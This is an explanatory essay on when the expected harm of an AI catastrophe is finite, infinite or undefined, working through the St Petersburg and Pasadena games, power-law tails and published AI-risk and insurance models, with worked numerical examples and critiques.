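# When the Expected Harm of an AI Catastrophe Is Well Defined

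## What must be true for an expected-harm calculation to have an answer?

Expected harm is the average damage that an uncertain event would do, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The idea comes from gambling. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how two players should divide the stakes of an unfinished game, and both reasoned that a future gain is worth its size times the chance of getting it. Insurers and safety engineers now apply the same arithmetic to losses. People use it too when they multiply the probability of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) by the number of people it would kill, and use the product to decide how much prevention is worth.

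Expected harm is always finite when a model has a finite list of outcomes, each doing a finite amount of harm. If the model puts no upper limit on harm, this weighted average may be infinite or have no value. These two failures have different causes and consequences, but whether either occurs depends on how fast the probabilities shrink as the harm grows.

### The harm function and its average

Let X be the uncertain quantity, such as the number of deaths, the amount of money lost, or a measure of how much control humans have lost over a system. The harm function, g, converts each value of X into an amount of harm, g(X). The expected harm is E[g(X)], the probability-weighted average of g(X). Keeping X and g separate is useful because it distinguishes the probability of each outcome from the judgement about how bad that outcome would be.

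Suppose that an AI failure causes no deaths with probability 0.90, 100 deaths with probability 0.09 and 10,000 deaths with probability 0.01. If harm is the number of deaths, so that g(x) = x, the expected harm is 0 + 9 + 100 = 109. An analyst who thinks that a disaster a hundred times larger is far more than a hundred times worse might instead use g(x) = x², which gives 900 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,900. The worst outcome accounts for about 92% of the total under the linear function and 99.9% under the quadratic one, even though the probabilities are the same.

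Both functions appear in the literature on AI catastrophe. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system that jumps to a distant, dangerous state once a control parameter passes a threshold. It measures the loss with a function g whose values range from zero to infinity, and gives two unbounded examples, |x| and x².

The general formula has one version for an X that takes separate values and another for an X that varies continuously, with probability density f:

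E[g(X)] = Σ g(x) · Pr(X = x)

E[g(X)] = ∫ g(x) f(x) dx

Statisticians call this the "law of the unconscious statistician", because people tend to use it as if it were the definition of the expectation. Strictly it is a theorem. The definition works with the harm itself: list every possible amount of harm y, find the probability that g(X) equals y, and add up the products. The theorem says that one can skip this and sum over the values of X directly. To get from one sum to the other, one collects all the values of X that lead to the same harm (with g(x) = x², for instance, −1 and 1 both lead to a harm of 1). Collecting terms means reordering them, and reordering an infinite sum with terms of both signs is safe only under a condition:

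E|g(X)| < ∞

The sum or integral must stay finite even when every negative term is made positive. Mathematicians call this absolute convergence. When it holds, the expectation is a finite number that doesn't depend on the order in which the terms are added.

### Finite, infinite or undefined

Some textbooks and course notes, including notes from Eastern Illinois University, call an expectation "undefined" whenever the sum of absolute values diverges. This convention is legitimate, but it does not distinguish an infinite average from one that does not exist, and that difference matters for harm.

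A finer definition comes from the way mathematicians construct the integral. The lecture notes MIT's *Abstract Integration* build it in three steps. For a function with finitely many values, the integral is a weighted sum, as in the example with 109 expected deaths. For a function that is never negative, one approximates from below with functions of that simple kind and takes the least upper bound of their integrals, which may be infinity. A function with both signs is split in two. Its positive part, g₊, equals g wherever g is above zero and equals zero elsewhere; its negative part, g₋, does the same for the values below zero, with the sign reversed. The expectation is then

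E[g(X)] = E[g₊(X)] − E[g₋(X)]

If g measures net harm, meaning harm minus benefit, then E[g₊(X)] averages over the outcomes that are bad on balance and E[g₋(X)] over the ones that are good on balance. When both are finite, so is the expectation. When only the harm side diverges, the expectation is plus infinity, and when only the benefit side does, it is minus infinity. When both diverge, the formula gives infinity minus infinity, so the expectation is undefined. According to the MIT notes, this is the only way an integral can fail to exist.

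If g measures only harm and is therefore never negative, its expectation can be infinite but not undefined. There is no negative part to subtract, and the order of adding does not matter because a sum of non-negative terms is the least upper bound of the sums of all finite subsets of its terms. This applies to Perrier's loss function, which is never negative.

An expected-harm calculation can contain negative terms if the modeller subtracts the benefits of AI from its harms, or subtracts the harm under one policy from the harm under another. The second case is easy to overlook because each policy taken alone may involve only harm.

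Authors use these terms differently. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, require absolute convergence but note in a footnote that one may also allow a value when only one side diverges. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, call every distribution with E|X| = ∞ "infinite-mean", including some whose mean is undefined in the sense used here.

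### An infinite expectation: the St Petersburg game

The standard example of an infinite expectation is three centuries old. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, and his cousin Daniel published the best-known treatment in 1738, in the journal of the St Petersburg academy. In the modern version someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n tosses. The same numbers can describe harm. Imagine an incident in which every attempt at containment has an even chance of working and the death toll doubles with each attempt, so that success on the first try leaves 2 dead, success on the second 4, and so on. The expected toll is

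½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

None of the outcomes is infinite. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* stresses, the coin always produces some finite payoff, and usually a small one: half the time it is 2, and three times out of four it is no more than 4. The infinity belongs to the average alone. One can see what it amounts to by calling the game off early. If nothing happens unless heads comes up within ten tosses, the expectation is 10; within eleven tosses it is 11; within a hundred it is 100. The full game has a higher expectation than every one of these. (A limit on the size of the harm would evidently produce a finite answer, though one that depends on the limit.)

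With a different g, the sum for the same coin game can be finite. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed valuing money by its square root. With g(x) = √x, the terms of the sum shrink by a factor of √2 at each step instead of all equaling 1, and the total is about 2.41.

This fix works for the payoffs as given, but not for all payoffs. The mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that one can always raise the prizes enough to offset the flattening of the valuation. If g has no upper limit, then for each n there is some outcome whose harm is at least 2ⁿ. If that outcome has probability 1/2ⁿ, every term of the sum is again at least 1, and the expected harm is infinite. Expected harm is therefore finite under every probability distribution if and only if the harm function is bounded.

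### An undefined expectation: the Pasadena game and the Cauchy distribution

For nearly three hundred years the literature on such games was mostly about infinite values. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, introduced a game with no value at all, which they called the Pasadena game. Again someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, on toss n. The payoff has size 2ⁿ/n, and its sign alternates: positive for odd n, negative for even n. Reading positive numbers as net harm and negative ones as net benefit, the possible outcomes are 2, −2, 8/3, −4, 32/5 and so on. Multiplying each by its probability, 1/2ⁿ, gives

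1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

Added up in this order, the terms approach the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. That looks like a perfectly good expected harm, slightly on the bad side of zero. But now take the same terms and let two benefits follow each harm:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − …

Every term of the original sum appears here exactly once. Subtracting the first benefit in each group from the harm before it gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, 1/5 − 1/10 = 1/10, and so on. The sum becomes 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is the original sum with each term halved, so the total is now half of ln 2, about 0.35.

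The split into positive and negative parts explains how this can happen. The harms alone contribute 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, which grows without limit, and so do the benefits, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + …. The expectation is therefore infinity minus infinity. The figure of 0.69 came from combining harms and benefits at a particular rate, and other rates give other totals. A total of 2, for example, results from adding harms until the running total passes 2 (this takes eight of them, 1 + 1/3 + … + 1/15, or about 2.02), then adding a benefit, which brings the total down to about 1.52, then adding harms until it passes 2 again, and so on. There are always enough harms and benefits left to continue, because each series diverges by itself, and the overshoots shrink towards zero because the terms do. Bernhard Riemann gave this construction for any target. *The Rearrangement Number* (2016), a paper on how many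 reorderings it takes to disrupt all such sums, notes that Riemann credited his teacher Dirichlet with seeing the difference between series that converge absolutely and series that converge only in a suitable order.

Nover and Hájek argue that the order in which a game's payoffs are listed should not affect its value. They consider a set of cards, each stating the payoff for one possible number of tosses. Dropping the cards and picking them up in a different sequence does not change the game. Likewise, sorting a spreadsheet of AI scenarios by probability, date or type of accident adds no information about the world. Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations In Order*, argues instead that decision theory is rightly sensitive to order, but he grants that some games have no value even when the order is fixed. In his Alternating St Petersburg game, the payoffs are 2ⁿ with alternating signs, so the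 sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, and the running total alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

Continuous quantities raise the same difficulty, and the usual example is the Cauchy distribution. Its density is

f(x) = 1 / (π(1 + x²))

which draws a symmetrical hump around zero, not unlike the familiar bell curve but with much heavier tails. By symmetry one would expect the mean to be zero. But the positive half of the integral, taken from 0 up to M, equals ln(1 + M²)/(2π), and this goes to infinity as M grows, though slowly. The negative half goes to minus infinity at the same pace. If one cuts both tails off at the same distance, from −M to M, the halves cancel and the answer is 0 for every M. If one cuts at −M and 2M instead, the answer approaches (ln 2)/π, about 0.22. Both procedures cover the whole line in the end.

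Lecture notes from Tel Aviv University define the expected value of a variable that is unbounded in both directions by splitting its range at a chosen point, taking the limit on each side separately, and then adding the results. This definition doesn't allow trimming both ends together. A modeller who assumes that the best and worst futures are equally likely and "cancel out" is doing this. The cancellation is valid if each side has a finite average, but otherwise it is an extra assumption.

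### The power-law test

None of these games is a realistic model of a disaster. A simpler family of distributions is more useful for judging the models that people do build. Suppose that X is at least 1 and that the probability of exceeding any larger value x is

Pr(X > x) = x^(−a)

This is the Pareto distribution, the simplest case of a power-law tail, and a is its tail index. With a = 1, an outcome ten times larger is ten times less likely to be exceeded, and with a = 2 it is a hundred times less likely. Extreme outcomes are more common when a is lower. The St Petersburg game is close to the case a = 1, since its chance of exceeding x is always between 1/x and 2/x.

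Now let harm grow as a power of X, so that g(x) = x^p. The density of X is a · x^(−a−1), and the expected harm is therefore

E[X^p] = ∫ x^p · a x^(−a−1) dx = a ∫ x^(p−a−1) dx, from 1 to infinity

If p is smaller than a, the expected harm is finite and equals a/(a − p). If p equals a, the integrand is a multiple of 1/x, and its integral grows logarithmically without limit. If p is larger than a, the integral grows even faster. The expected harm is infinite in both of these cases.

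Take a = 1.5. Linear harm has p = 1, and its mean is 1.5/0.5 = 3. Quadratic harm has p = 2, which exceeds 1.5, so its mean is infinite. (Anyone who plugs p = 2 into the formula regardless gets −3, an impossible average for a quantity that is never below 1.) The contrast shows up if one counts only the outcomes up to some size and then raises that size:

| Outcomes counted | Contribution to mean linear harm | Contribution to mean quadratic harm |
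|---|---|---|
| X up to 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| X up to 10,000 | 2.97 | 297 |
| X up to 1,000,000 | 2.997 | 2,997 |
| All | 3 | infinite |

In the linear column, outcomes above 10,000 add only 0.03 to the mean. In the quadratic column, each hundredfold extension of the range multiplies the total by about ten, and there is no reasonable point to stop.

A Pareto tail is enough to make some moments infinite, even if the distribution is not exactly Pareto. *Economic Networks* (2022) defines a variable X as having a Pareto tail if, for some positive a, x^a · Pr(X > x) converges to a positive constant as x grows. E[X^r] is then infinite for every r at or above a. The shape of the distribution at ordinary values affects the size of a finite mean but not whether the mean is finite. This makes it hard to judge from data whether the mean is finite, because most observations are ordinary values.

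Published figures describe the tail with different parameters, so readers need to check which one is reported before applying the test. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses the exponent of the density, which is a + 1, so the mean is finite only above 2 and the mean square only above 3. Work on extreme values often uses the generalised Pareto distribution, whose shape parameter ξ equals 1/a when the tail is heavy. A larger ξ means a heavier tail, and the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

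Indices near or below 1 occur in practice. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents, the same range for losses from cyber incidents, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. At such values, even linear harm fails the test. Simple mechanisms can also produce indices this low. Chen and Wang observe that if U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then 1/U has an infinite mean. Its tail is exactly 1/x. Harm would behave this way if it were inversely proportional to a safety margin and all margins from 0 to 1 were equally likely.

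Expected harm can be finite even when the harm function g is unbounded, provided the tail of the distribution is thin enough. For the exponential distribution, Pr(X > x) = e^(−x), linear harm has mean 1, quadratic harm has mean 2, and even the tenth power of X has a finite mean, 3,628,800. The expectation can become infinite if harm also grows exponentially. With g(x) = e^x, the growth in harm exactly offsets the fall in probability and the expectation is infinite, whereas with g(x) = e^(x/2) it is 2. Expected harm can also be finite under a very heavy tail if harm rises slowly. For a power-law tail with a = 0.7, the mean of X is infinite, but the mean of √X is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. Neither a harm function nor a distribution can therefore be judged "too extreme" without knowing the other.

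### What happens to comparisons between policies

People compute expected harm mostly to compare options, and infinite values can make a worse option tie with a better one. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game pays one dollar more than the St Petersburg game however the coin falls. If we replace dollars with deaths, the Petrograd game becomes a policy that kills one more person than the alternative in every possible scenario. That policy is plainly worse, but both policies have infinite expected harm, so they tie, and they would still tie if it killed a million more people.

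When the expected harm of a catastrophe is infinite, making the catastrophe less likely does not reduce it. Suppose that one policy leaves a 10% chance of a St Petersburg disaster and another cuts the chance to one in a billion. A billionth of infinity is still infinity, so the expected harm is the same under both. Any policy with a finite expected harm, however large, ranks above both of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a form of contagion, citing Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson for the point that any non-zero credence in such a game makes the whole expectation infinite. Giving extra weight to large disasters does not make the expectation finite either. Chen and Wang note that if a positive loss has an infinite mean, so does any increasing convex function of it, which covers the standard ways of expressing aversion to risk.

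Averaging the difference between two policies, instead of subtracting their averages, sometimes avoids the tie. If the same coin governs both games, Petrograd minus St Petersburg equals 1 in every scenario, so the average difference is 1. But if separate coins decide the two outcomes, the difference can be hugely positive or hugely negative, both parts of its expectation diverge, and the result is undefined. The usual rule that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations does not help, because, according to the MIT notes, it applies only when the sum of the expectations is well defined. So the difference between two policies can be undefined even when each involves nothing but harm. Whether it is undefined may depend on how the modeller links the scenarios under one policy to the scenarios under the other, and separate forecasts for each policy do not contain that information.

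If an option's expectation is undefined, expected value theory cannot rank it even as tied with another option. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) compares the Pasadena game with a certain payoff of 100 and concludes that a rule based on expectations permits either choice, since the game has no expected value that could be above or below 100. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson 2026) extends the point to a choice between two breakfast cereals. The choice makes no difference to the long-run future, so both options carry the same probability distribution over its total value. If that distribution has an undefined expectation, expected value theory cannot rank the cereals as equally good, or even rank one of them as equal to itself, because there are no expected values to compare.

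This failure also affects any otherwise ordinary set of prospects that includes a chance of a Pasadena game, however small, because the harm side and the benefit side of the average both become infinite. Wilkinson thinks the total value of humanity's future may really have a distribution of this kind. Several theorists have proposed ranking such gambles anyway, by stochastic dominance or by some extension of expected value.

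Without such an addition, the standard axioms of decision theory leave the values of some games open. Nover and Hájek also described an Altadena game, which pays one dollar more than the Pasadena game on every outcome, so anyone who wants dollars should prefer it. But the statistician Terrence Fine proved that the axioms are consistent with any finite values for the two games, including a higher value for Pasadena. In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover regard this as a reductio of the standard theory and ask for new axioms.

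## Which models of AI catastrophe give an infinite expected harm?

Few published models of AI catastrophe give an infinite expected harm. Most give a finite one because they use a harm distribution with an upper limit or a thin tail, often to keep the mathematics simple. The clearest candidate for an infinite mean is Perrier's threshold model, where the result depends on the sign of one exponent.

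### A loss that explodes at the threshold

Perrier describes an AI system by a single number x, which might measure how misaligned it is. A control parameter α influences x. Perrier doesn't specify what α represents, but it could be the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on the system's safeguards. The system stays in a safe state near x = 0 while α is below a critical value α_c, and jumps to a distant state x̃(α) when α exceeds it. The harm Y is zero below the threshold and g(x̃(α)) above it. Y is random because α fluctuates at random.

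Whether Y has a finite mean depends on how x̃ behaves above α_c. In one version, x̃ = C(α − α_c)^(−m) for some positive m, so the state goes to infinity as α approaches the threshold from above. With g(x) = |x|^p, the harm is

Y = C^p (α − α_c)^(−mp)

Solving for α shows that the harm exceeds a large value y only in a narrow strip just above the threshold:

0 < α − α_c < C^(1/m) · y^(−1/(mp))

If α has a continuous, positive density f at α_c, the probability of landing in the strip is roughly that density times the strip's width:

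Pr(Y > y) ≈ f(α_c) · C^(1/m) · y^(−1/(mp))

This is a power-law tail with index 1/(mp). The mean is finite only if the index is above 1 (by the test in the previous section), which requires mp < 1.

When m = 1/2, linear harm, g(x) = |x|, has tail index 2 and a finite mean, while quadratic harm, g(x) = x², has index 1 and an infinite mean. For example, suppose that C = 1 and that α has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, in which case its distance u above the threshold is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The expected linear harm is then 0.01 times the integral of u^(−1/2) from 0 to 1, or 0.02. The expected quadratic harm is 0.01 times the integral of 1/u over the same range, which diverges slowly. Leaving out crossings by less than a thousandth gives an expected quadratic harm of 0.069, and leaving out only those by less than a millionth gives 0.138.

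Making crossings rarer does not by itself make the mean quadratic harm finite. That depends on the probability density of α immediately above α_c. The mean would be finite if this density fell to zero in proportion to the distance from the threshold. It would also be finite if α could never land within some fixed distance above α_c, since the harm would then have a maximum. Perrier recommends monitoring such parameters and bounding their distributions away from the threshold. This is the right advice in this version of the model because such a bound makes the mean harm finite, though the paper does not give that reason.

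One reason to doubt this version, however, is that it assigns the worst harm to systems just past the threshold and comparatively little to systems far beyond it. If α were computing power, a training run slightly over the limit would be more dangerous than one at ten times the limit. It is hard to think of a mechanism that would work like this.

### A loss that grows beyond the threshold

Perrier's own working example behaves differently. It uses the potential V(x) = x³ − αx, an energy-like function whose local minimum is the system's stable state. Setting the derivative, 3x² − α, to zero puts the minimum at x = √(α/3), so α_c is 0 and the state grows away from zero as (α − α_c)^(1/2). Nothing explodes. (Below the threshold this potential has no stable state at all, so it fits the story of a safe system that suddenly jumps rather poorly.)

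In general, if x̃ = C(α − α_c)^m, the harm is C^p (α − α_c)^(mp), and it exceeds y when

α − α_c > C^(−1/m) · y^(1/(mp))

Extreme harm now comes from extreme values of α, so the tail of the harm depends on the tail of α. If α has an upper limit, perhaps because computing power is limited, so does the harm. If the tail of α is exponential, the harm has a finite mean whatever m and p are. If α has a power-law tail with index b, the harm has one with index b/(mp), and its mean is finite only if mp < b. For m = 1/2 the results are:

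| State above the threshold | Distribution of α | Mean linear harm | Mean quadratic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explodes at the threshold | Positive density at the threshold | finite | infinite |
| Grows from the threshold | Upper limit | finite | finite |
| Grows from the threshold | Exponential tail | finite | finite |
| Grows from the threshold | Power-law tail, index 0.8 | finite | infinite |
| Grows from the threshold | Power-law tail, index 0.4 | infinite | infinite |

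Perrier's proof switches between the two versions. Perrier first assumes that the state goes to infinity at the threshold, and concludes that for large y the harm exceeds y exactly when α > α_c + η(y), where η(y) shrinks to zero. Under that assumption the inequality should be reversed, because large harm requires α to be within η(y) of the threshold. As written, the probability of harm above y would approach the whole probability of a crossing as y grows, so every crossing would in effect do infinite harm. The proof then lists both power laws and continues with the growing one, for which η(y) goes to infinity instead of zero.

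So the paper's conclusion that the harm has a "Pareto-like" tail holds in the exploding version if α has positive density at the threshold, and in the growing version only if α itself has a power-law tail. Perrier does not ask whether the mean exists in either version. The paper also allows for the state to become very large above the threshold without going to infinity. The harm near the threshold is then bounded, and only the upper tail of α can make the mean infinite.

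### The generalised Pareto distribution

Perrier ends with the generalised Pareto distribution, which statisticians commonly use to describe the largest losses in a set. One picks a high level of loss u (this is a cut-off on the loss scale and has nothing to do with α_c) and looks only at the losses above it. For a wide class of distributions these follow approximately the formula

Pr(Y > y | Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(y − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

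Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum, at u − β/ξ. As ξ approaches zero the tail becomes exponential, and if ξ is positive it is a power law with index 1/ξ. Integrating the formula gives the average amount by which losses above u exceed it:

E[Y − u | Y > u] = β/(1 − ξ), if ξ < 1

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) applies the method to the losses of an automated decision policy and gives the same condition for a finite tail expectation. The average rises steeply as ξ nears 1. With β at $1 billion, it is $2 billion for ξ = 0.5, $10 billion for ξ = 0.9 and $100 billion for ξ = 0.99.

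Real losses can fall on the boundary between a finite and an infinite mean. In *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, Albrecher and Beirlant (2025) show a set of marine liability claims for which the estimate of ξ ranges from 0.8 to 1.1, depending on how many of the largest claims it includes. They call the existence of the mean "questionable".

In the exploding version of the threshold model, ξ equals mp. In the growing version with a power-law α, it equals mp/b. Perrier writes that ξ "can be matched to the exponent 1/(mp)", which is easy to misread because 1/ξ equals 1/(mp) in the exploding version. Someone who set ξ to 1/(mp) would get ξ = 2 for linear harm with m = 1/2 and wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite.

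### Frequency times severity

Insurers usually estimate how often losses occur separately from how large they are. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI catastrophes that have never happened. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that a separate group of underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Their model is a US terrorism insurance exercise in which insurers were asked to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

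The simplest mathematical form they give is a compound Poisson process. Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, N(t) of them have occurred by time t, and each causes an independent loss Z from the same distribution:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

E[X(t)] = λt · E[Z]

The expected number of catastrophes, λt, is always finite, so the expected total harm is finite if and only if the mean severity is finite. If a catastrophe occurs once every 20 years on average and severity has an exponential distribution with a mean of $10 billion, the expected loss is $0.5 billion a year. If severity instead has a Pareto distribution that starts at $1 billion, the expected loss depends on the tail index. With an index of 1.1, the mean severity is $11 billion and the expected loss is $0.55 billion a year, close to the exponential case. With an index of 1.01, the expected loss is about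 $5 billion a year, and with an index of 1 or less, it is infinite at any arrival rate above zero.

Carpenter and colleagues use exponential severities as an example and later allow a more general distribution, but they assume that it has a finite mean and a moment-generating function, from which one can calculate the mean, the variance and all the higher moments. The second assumption is much stronger than the first because it excludes every power law, even those with a finite mean, since their higher moments are infinite. They also write that their framework can handle catastrophe distributions with "massive extrema". The underlying process can, but if the tail follows a power law, their formula for the expected loss works only if the tail index is above 1, and their formula for its variance only if the index is above 2.

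In practice, the procedure would always produce a finite estimate, because it combines finitely many scenarios and underwriters would assign each one a finite rate and a finite loss. But the estimate might not converge as the writers add scenarios. If each new type of catastrophe they thought of caused ten times the loss of the last and were a tenth as likely, each would add the same amount to the total. The estimate also omits any catastrophe that nobody has yet imagined.

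Carpenter and colleagues mention a cruder way to get an infinite expected harm, which is to assign an infinite loss to one imagined scenario. They regard this as naïve, and say that an exercise that includes the end of the world should also consider how people would respond. The mean is then infinite because the modeller assumed an infinite loss, not because of the tail of the loss distribution.

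Two recent frameworks also multiply probability by severity without limiting the severity. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, defines expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm, times the mean severity of that harm. Severity can be any non-negative number. Srivastava states the assumption that the expectation exists and requires users to disclose heavy tails, which is more than most authors do, but the method includes no test for heavy tails.

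*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, multiplies severity, probability and usage. It relies on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, to set an upper bound on severity. That seems too optimistic, because the worst failure testers find gives only a lower bound on how bad the harm can be.

### Models with a built-in limit

The most developed numerical models of AI misuse, from the organisation SaferAI, give a finite expected harm whatever estimates the experts give. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often a dangerous sequence of events starts, the probability that it runs to completion, and the resulting harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine types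 of cyberattack and expresses the risk as expected economic damage per year.

Experts give a best guess for each quantity, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. The modellers fit a distribution to these answers. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1. For the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack they use a PERT distribution, which has a minimum L, a most likely value M and a maximum H, and whose mean is

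(L + 4M + H)/6

Since every factor has a maximum, so does the product, and the expected damage can't be infinite, though it can still depend heavily on H. If damage is at least $1 million and most likely $5 million, a maximum of $100 million gives a mean of about $20 million, and a maximum of $1 billion gives about $170 million. The fitting procedure chooses H to match the experts' ranges, so H doesn't show that greater damage is impossible. Murray and colleagues prefer bounded distributions partly because these rule out "unrealistic or impossible estimates". Bounds are natural for probabilities, which can't exceed 1, but dollar damage has no equally obvious upper limit. The experts' estimates of AI's effect also varied much more for the quantities than for the probabilities, so the artificial limits apply where the experts disagreed most.

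The SaferAI team acknowledges part of this. Its three-point estimates describe uncertainty about the average, not the full spread of individual outcomes, so Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate total risk when distributions have fat tails. They recommend modelling tail risk separately.

A contract can also set the limit. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) treats AI services with usage caps as a form of insurance. In one of its catastrophe scenarios, a model failure triggers claims on all of a seller's contracts at once, and only the exposure cap in the contracts bounds the severity. The cap makes the seller's expected loss finite, but it does not limit the damage that the failure does to everyone else.

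### Yes-or-no outcomes and open-ended categories

Other work avoids the question by estimating only the probability of an event. Murray and colleagues, for example, cite Luca Righetti's estimates of how much AI would raise the probability of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. If harm counts as 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it does not, the expected harm equals the probability of the event. It is therefore always finite, but an epidemic that kills thousands counts the same as one that kills billions.

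Expert surveys that ask about severity seem more informative. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The scale, which MIT FutureTech has published online, starts with losses below $10,000 and ends with a "catastrophic" level. For financial loss that level is "$100B-10T+", and for physical harm it is more than a million deaths "or existential threat to humanity". On average, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm if current practices continue.

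To turn this into an expected loss, one must also assume how losses are distributed within the top category. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the whole 21.5% refers to financial loss:

| Assumption about losses in the top category | Mean loss in the category | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always $100 billion | $100 billion | $21.5 billion |
| Power law from $100 billion, index 2 | $200 billion | $43 billion |
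| Power law from $100 billion, index 1.1 | $1.1 trillion | $237 billion |
| Always $10 trillion | $10 trillion | $2.15 trillion |
| Power law from $100 billion, index 1 | infinite | infinite |

The experts' answers are the same in every row. (There is a smaller problem lower down the scale. The "severe" level stops at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no category, as Saeri and colleagues point out.)

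The survey reports a "mean severity" for each risk, 3.49 out of 5 for dangerous capabilities, but this is an average of the level numbers from 1 to 5. In that average, a catastrophe counts as five times as bad as negligible harm, although each step on the financial scale is roughly a factor of a hundred. Competitive pressure between developers has the same mean severity, 3.49, even though the experts put its chance of catastrophe at 16.6%. Srivastava advises against averaging ordered levels as if they were numbers, and suggests reporting the probability of reaching a stated level instead. Saeri and colleagues also report that probability, which is more informative than the mean severity.

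Asking experts how likely a loss above $10 trillion is, given a loss above $100 billion, could narrow the range in the table. Under a power law, the probability is 0.01% with index 2, about 0.6% with index 1.1, and 1% with index 1. An expert's answer could distinguish a mean loss of $1.1 trillion from an infinite one only if the expert could reliably tell 0.6% from 1% and the power law continued beyond $10 trillion.

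## Can data show whether mean harm is finite?

Experts may not be able to judge tail probabilities that finely, so an analyst might turn to records of past disasters instead. The average loss in such records is always finite, because every observed loss is finite. As Chen and Wang point out, this is true whatever distribution the losses come from, so a finite average is no evidence against an infinite mean. The useful evidence is how the average changes as observations accumulate, and the shape of the tail.

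### What a sample average does when the mean is infinite

If the true mean is finite, the average of n independent observations approaches it as n grows (the law of large numbers). If losses have a power-law tail with an index a below 1, the true mean is infinite and the average does not converge. Corral (2020) notes in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* that the largest of n observations and the sum of all n then both grow roughly as n^(1/a). The average, which is the sum divided by n, therefore grows roughly as n^(1/a − 1).

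With a = 0.7, a hundred times as much data makes the average about seven times larger. The average rises in jumps because most new observations are small and lower it slightly, but occasionally one is comparable to the sum of all earlier observations.

One can work out how much the largest observation matters. For a Pareto distribution that starts at 1, the chance that all n observations fall below x is (1 − x^(−a))^n. Setting this to one half gives the median size of the largest observation, about (n/0.69)^(1/a), and dividing by n gives its contribution to the average:

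| Number of observations | Contribution of the largest, index 0.7 (infinite mean) | Contribution of the largest, index 1.5 (mean of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 87 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 629 | 0.01 |

The average of a real record can depend on a single event in this way. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) compiles the death tolls of 72 epidemics since 429 BC. The average is 4.9 million deaths and the median is 76,000. Without the Black Death, the average would be about 3 million.

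Monte Carlo estimates mislead in the same way because they are also sample averages, taken over the harm in many random scenarios that a computer draws from a model. In the exploding version of Perrier's threshold model, for example, crossings have a probability of 1% and the expected quadratic harm is infinite. Yet a million runs would typically give an estimate of about 0.1, and each tenfold increase in runs would add only about 0.02. An analyst could easily mistake this slow growth for convergence. The software would also print a standard error, but it would be meaningless because the variance is infinite as well.

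Sample averages can be badly wrong even when the mean is finite. Corral fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, to the 72 epidemics, cutting it off below 1,000 deaths. The tail of a log-normal eventually falls faster than any power law, so its mean is always finite. Corral then asked how many deaths to expect from an epidemic that has already killed a million people, as Covid-19 had at the time. The 18 recorded epidemics of that size killed 21 million people on average, while the fitted log-normal gives about 109 million. Yet most of Corral's simulated histories of 72 epidemics had averages close to the recorded one, presumably because few of them included a large enough disaster. Under a power law with an index below 1, the expected death toll would be infinite.

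### How analysts estimate a tail index

Since the average is so unreliable, analysts estimate the tail index and check whether it is above 1. They choose a threshold u, keep only the k observations above it, and fit a power law to those. The best-known formula is the Hill estimator:

1/a = (1/k) · Σ ln(xᵢ/u)

Suppose the losses above a threshold of $1 million are $1.2 million, $1.6 million, $2.5 million, $5 million and $20 million. The natural logarithms of the losses divided by the threshold average 1.23, so the estimated tail index is 0.81, which implies an infinite mean. If the largest loss had been $6 million, the estimate would be 1.01, which implies a finite mean.

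The usual alternative is to fit the generalised Pareto distribution to the losses above the threshold and calculate the index a from its shape parameter, ξ = 1/a. This fit can return a ξ of zero or less, which would rule out a power law. As Corral points out, the Hill estimator assumes a power law from the start, so it always returns one, and its result is not evidence that the losses follow a power law.

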